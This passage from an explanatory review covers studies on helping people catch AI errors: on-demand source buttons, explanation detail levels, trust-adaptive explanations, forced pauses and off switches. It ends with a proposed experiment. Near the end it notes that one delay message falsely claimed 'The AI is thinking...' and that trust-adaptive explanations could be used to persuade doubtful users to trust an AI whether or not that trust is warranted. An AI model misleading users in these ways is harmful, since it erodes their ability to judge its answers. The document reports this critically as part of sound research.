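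Do and Geyer say their findings do not apply to flawed or biased systems, or to high-stakes decisions that need human oversight. They suggest letting users reveal hidden text by moving the mouse over it. Users could then check what the filter had removed, but they would have to think to look.

### Aids that people can turn off or call up

Showing an aid only on request reduces clutter, but people who never request it don't benefit. When Leiser and colleagues tested mock-ups, six of the nine participants counted a button for source links among the most helpful features, but two overlooked it. The researchers then built a tool that placed sources and further details behind buttons to avoid overburdening users.

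People looked at sources far more often when their task was to judge claims than when they asked ChatGPT their own questions, so a button may work well in a fact-checking tool but poorly in a general chatbot.

An off switch is useful if people check just as well with less information. Rai, Weiland and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Effect of Algorithm Transparency of Model Explanations*, compared three levels of detail. Their AI translated ordinary questions, such as which airport has the code AKO, into database queries. The 97 participants, all students without a programming background, saw the result of each query and judged whether the AI had got it right.

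The researchers randomly assigned everyone to one of three displays:

- a confidence score
- the score, with the words in the question that had influenced the AI most
- the score, with a step-by-step account of the query and the influential words for each step

Overall, participants were right about 60 percent of the time, only slightly more often than if they had accepted every answer, since 17 of the 30 answers (57 percent) were correct. The level of detail made little difference to accuracy, though people with the most detail tended to accept more answers and people with only a score tended to accept fewer.

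These results give some support to an off switch. Participants spent significantly longer reading the most detailed explanations without judging the answers more accurately, so a switch could have saved them time. But only the group with the middle level of explanation improved its judgements over the session. A user who found the highlighted words unhelpful and turned them off after a few questions might have missed that improvement.

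Participants couldn't choose their level of detail, so the study can't show what they would have chosen. If some people judge better with more detail and others with less, a switch could raise accuracy even though average accuracy was similar across the three levels. But people would need to know which level works best for them. Participants could have worked this out more easily than most chatbot users, because they learned after every question whether they had judged it correctly, and chatbot users seldom get such feedback.

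### Aids that adapt to the user, and forced pauses

An adaptive aid doesn't depend on users recognising their own mistakes. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tested aids that changed with people's trust. Participants with a university degree answered school-level science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from descriptions of their symptoms. For each of 30 problems, participants gave their own answer, saw the AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

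Most of the experiments used a simulated AI, and the reliance figures cover cases where the person had first disagreed with it. Doctors accepted 26 percent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 percent when it was lower. They rejected 68 percent of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40 percent otherwise.

The researchers showed people whose last trust rating was below 5 an explanation of why the AI's answer might be right, and people whose rating was above 8 an explanation of why it might be wrong. With the supporting explanations, people with low trust rejected correct advice 13 to 31 percent less often, depending on the task. With the counter-explanations, people with high trust accepted wrong advice 10 to 23 percent less often.

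Explanations of both kinds could simply have replaced one mistake with the other, but the combined rate of the two mistakes fell as well. A further experiment with an actual language model, with 30 people in each group, gave similar results:

| | Same display throughout | Explanations adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice rejected at low trust | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong advice accepted at high trust | 56.4% | 42.4% |
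| Accuracy of final decisions at low or high trust | 58.4% | 67.8% |

The timing of the explanations mattered. Doctors who saw supporting explanations for every problem made less accurate decisions than doctors who saw none. Counter-explanations also helped less when people saw them every time. When the AI was overconfident, always showing counter-explanations left highly trusting people worse off than showing no explanation. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that people may examine counter-explanations less closely when they always appear.

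The figures probably overstate the benefit of the adaptive aids. They cover only moments of low or high trust, and the aids can affect who reaches those moments. For example, if counter-explanations make the most gullible people less trusting, those people drop out of the high-trust group and its results improve. The gains were smaller when the researchers counted all the disagreements. People who saw a supporting explanation also had to wait 15 seconds before deciding, so some of the explanation's apparent effect could have come from the wait.

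#### Making people wait

Srinivasan and Thomason tested the effect of a delay alone, using science questions. When trust was high, participants had to consider the AI's advice for ten seconds before they could make a final decision. This reduced overreliance, although the pause gave them no new information. When trust was low, participants saw the message "The AI is thinking..." for ten seconds before the advice appeared, but this delay did not help.

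This doesn't show that pauses work only after an answer appears. The early delay was meant to get doubtful people to take the AI more seriously, and the researchers did not test it on people who trusted the AI too much. Participants had also already given their own answers, so they had little to do while they waited. A chatbot user who hasn't yet thought about the question might use a pause to form her own view. The message was untrue as well, since the AI did no extra reasoning during the delay.

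In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca and colleagues studied other ways to make people think about an AI's advice. According to Rai and colleagues' summary, these designs significantly reduced overreliance compared with simpler explanations. But participants preferred and trusted systems that seemed less demanding, even if they performed worse with those systems. Many users would probably turn off a forced pause if a product let them.

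#### Reading a user's trust

An adaptive aid needs an estimate of how much the user trusts the AI, but few people would rate their trust after every answer. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from what had happened in each session, including how often the AI had been right. The estimates from their five methods correlated with people's own ratings at only 0.25 to 0.51. None of the methods had an F1 score above 0.5 for detecting high or low trust. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases.

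Adapting to a user's trust also raises a question of honesty, because the system shows doubtful users only reasons to accept the answer and shows trusting users reasons to reject it. This may improve their decisions, but a company could use the same technique to persuade every doubtful user to trust the AI, whether or not that trust was warranted. Srinivasan and Thomason recommend telling users that the system is modelling their trust.

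### Who would use an off switch

A control that works well for the average user can still fail people who trust an AI completely. They may see no need for source passages and turn them off, but keep an explanation because they like being reassured that the answer is right.

In a made-up example, half of the users are wary and catch 70 percent of errors without an aid, while the other half are trusting and catch 30 percent. Source passages raise these figures to 80 and 60 percent. One-sided explanations lower them to 60 and 10 percent.

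| Average error detection | Source passages | One-sided explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has the aid | 50% | 50% |
| Everybody has the aid | 70% | 35% |
| Only wary users keep it | 55% | 45% |
| Only trusting users keep it | 65% | 40% |

If trusting users turn off the passages, the product loses three quarters of the gain. If trusting users keep the explanations while wary users turn them off, the switch prevents only a third of the harm. In both cases the switch helps trusting users least, and they miss the most errors.

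Some evidence suggests that people would choose this way. Among participants offered both evidence and explanations, those who said they relied more on the AI tended to use the explanations more. But they were choosing what to read, which is different from changing a setting.

Many people may never use the switch. More than half of the ChatGPT users who were shown citations did not move the mouse over any of them, so they seem unlikely to search a settings menu. Suppose an aid raises error detection by 20 points and one user in ten changes the default, which leaves the designer to choose for the other nine. If people who change settings benefit as much as everyone else, the average gain is 18 points when the aid is on by default and 2 points when it is off.

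People who do choose a setting may choose badly. The IBM employees preferred source marks to plain text although they rated checking as harder with the marks, so many of them would presumably have left the marks on. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' study liked the less demanding systems. A company can learn from people's preferences which display they will put up with, but not which one helps them catch errors.

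#### What a control offers to experts

Supporters of user controls can reply that a switch is easy to add and that people's needs differ. One U-Lens participant said simple labels could be enough for basic facts such as dates, while another needed the system's help with an unfamiliar topic in astronomy, so a single display is unlikely to suit both.

An aid can also get in the way of someone who already knows the answer. In the study with engineering entrance exams, people who said they immediately knew the answer did worse with a two-sided explanation than with none. These groups were small, but an off switch would make sense for such people.

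This is a good reason to offer the control but a weaker reason to rely on it. An expert who turns off an aid can use her own knowledge instead, but a novice may have nothing to replace it with. The control also causes problems if people misunderstand it, as two of the three early testers of the HILL slider did.

### An experiment that could test the advice

None of these studies measures how an off switch or a filter alone affects error detection. To measure this, researchers would need answers with known errors and a way to separate the effect of the aid from the habits of the people who choose to use it.

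Participants could first practise with the aid on and off, and say which setting they would keep. The researchers would then assign each person a setting at random, regardless of their choice. Among people who wanted the aid off, some would therefore work without it and others with it. If those with the aid caught more errors, an off switch would harm the people who used it. If both groups caught the same number and those without the aid were faster, Do and colleagues' advice would look sound for those users.

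Other participants would get a working switch, with the aid on by default for half of them and off for the rest. This would show how many participants change the setting and whether the default affects the number of errors they catch. The researchers would also have to record how many correct answers participants rejected, because someone who rejects every answer would catch every error.

Such an experiment would have to be much larger than the study of U-Lens. Suppose each person judges ten wrong answers, and two judgements by the same person correlate at 0.2. The experiment would need about 110 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share of wrong answers people catch. If only one person in five wanted the aid off, the researchers would have to recruit about 1,100 people to find enough of them for the main comparison.

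In a test of a filter, the software would also have to leave some of the planted errors unmarked, as real software does, and the researchers would have to count the marked and unmarked errors separately. Otherwise a filter could appear to help only because it had been given perfect scores.
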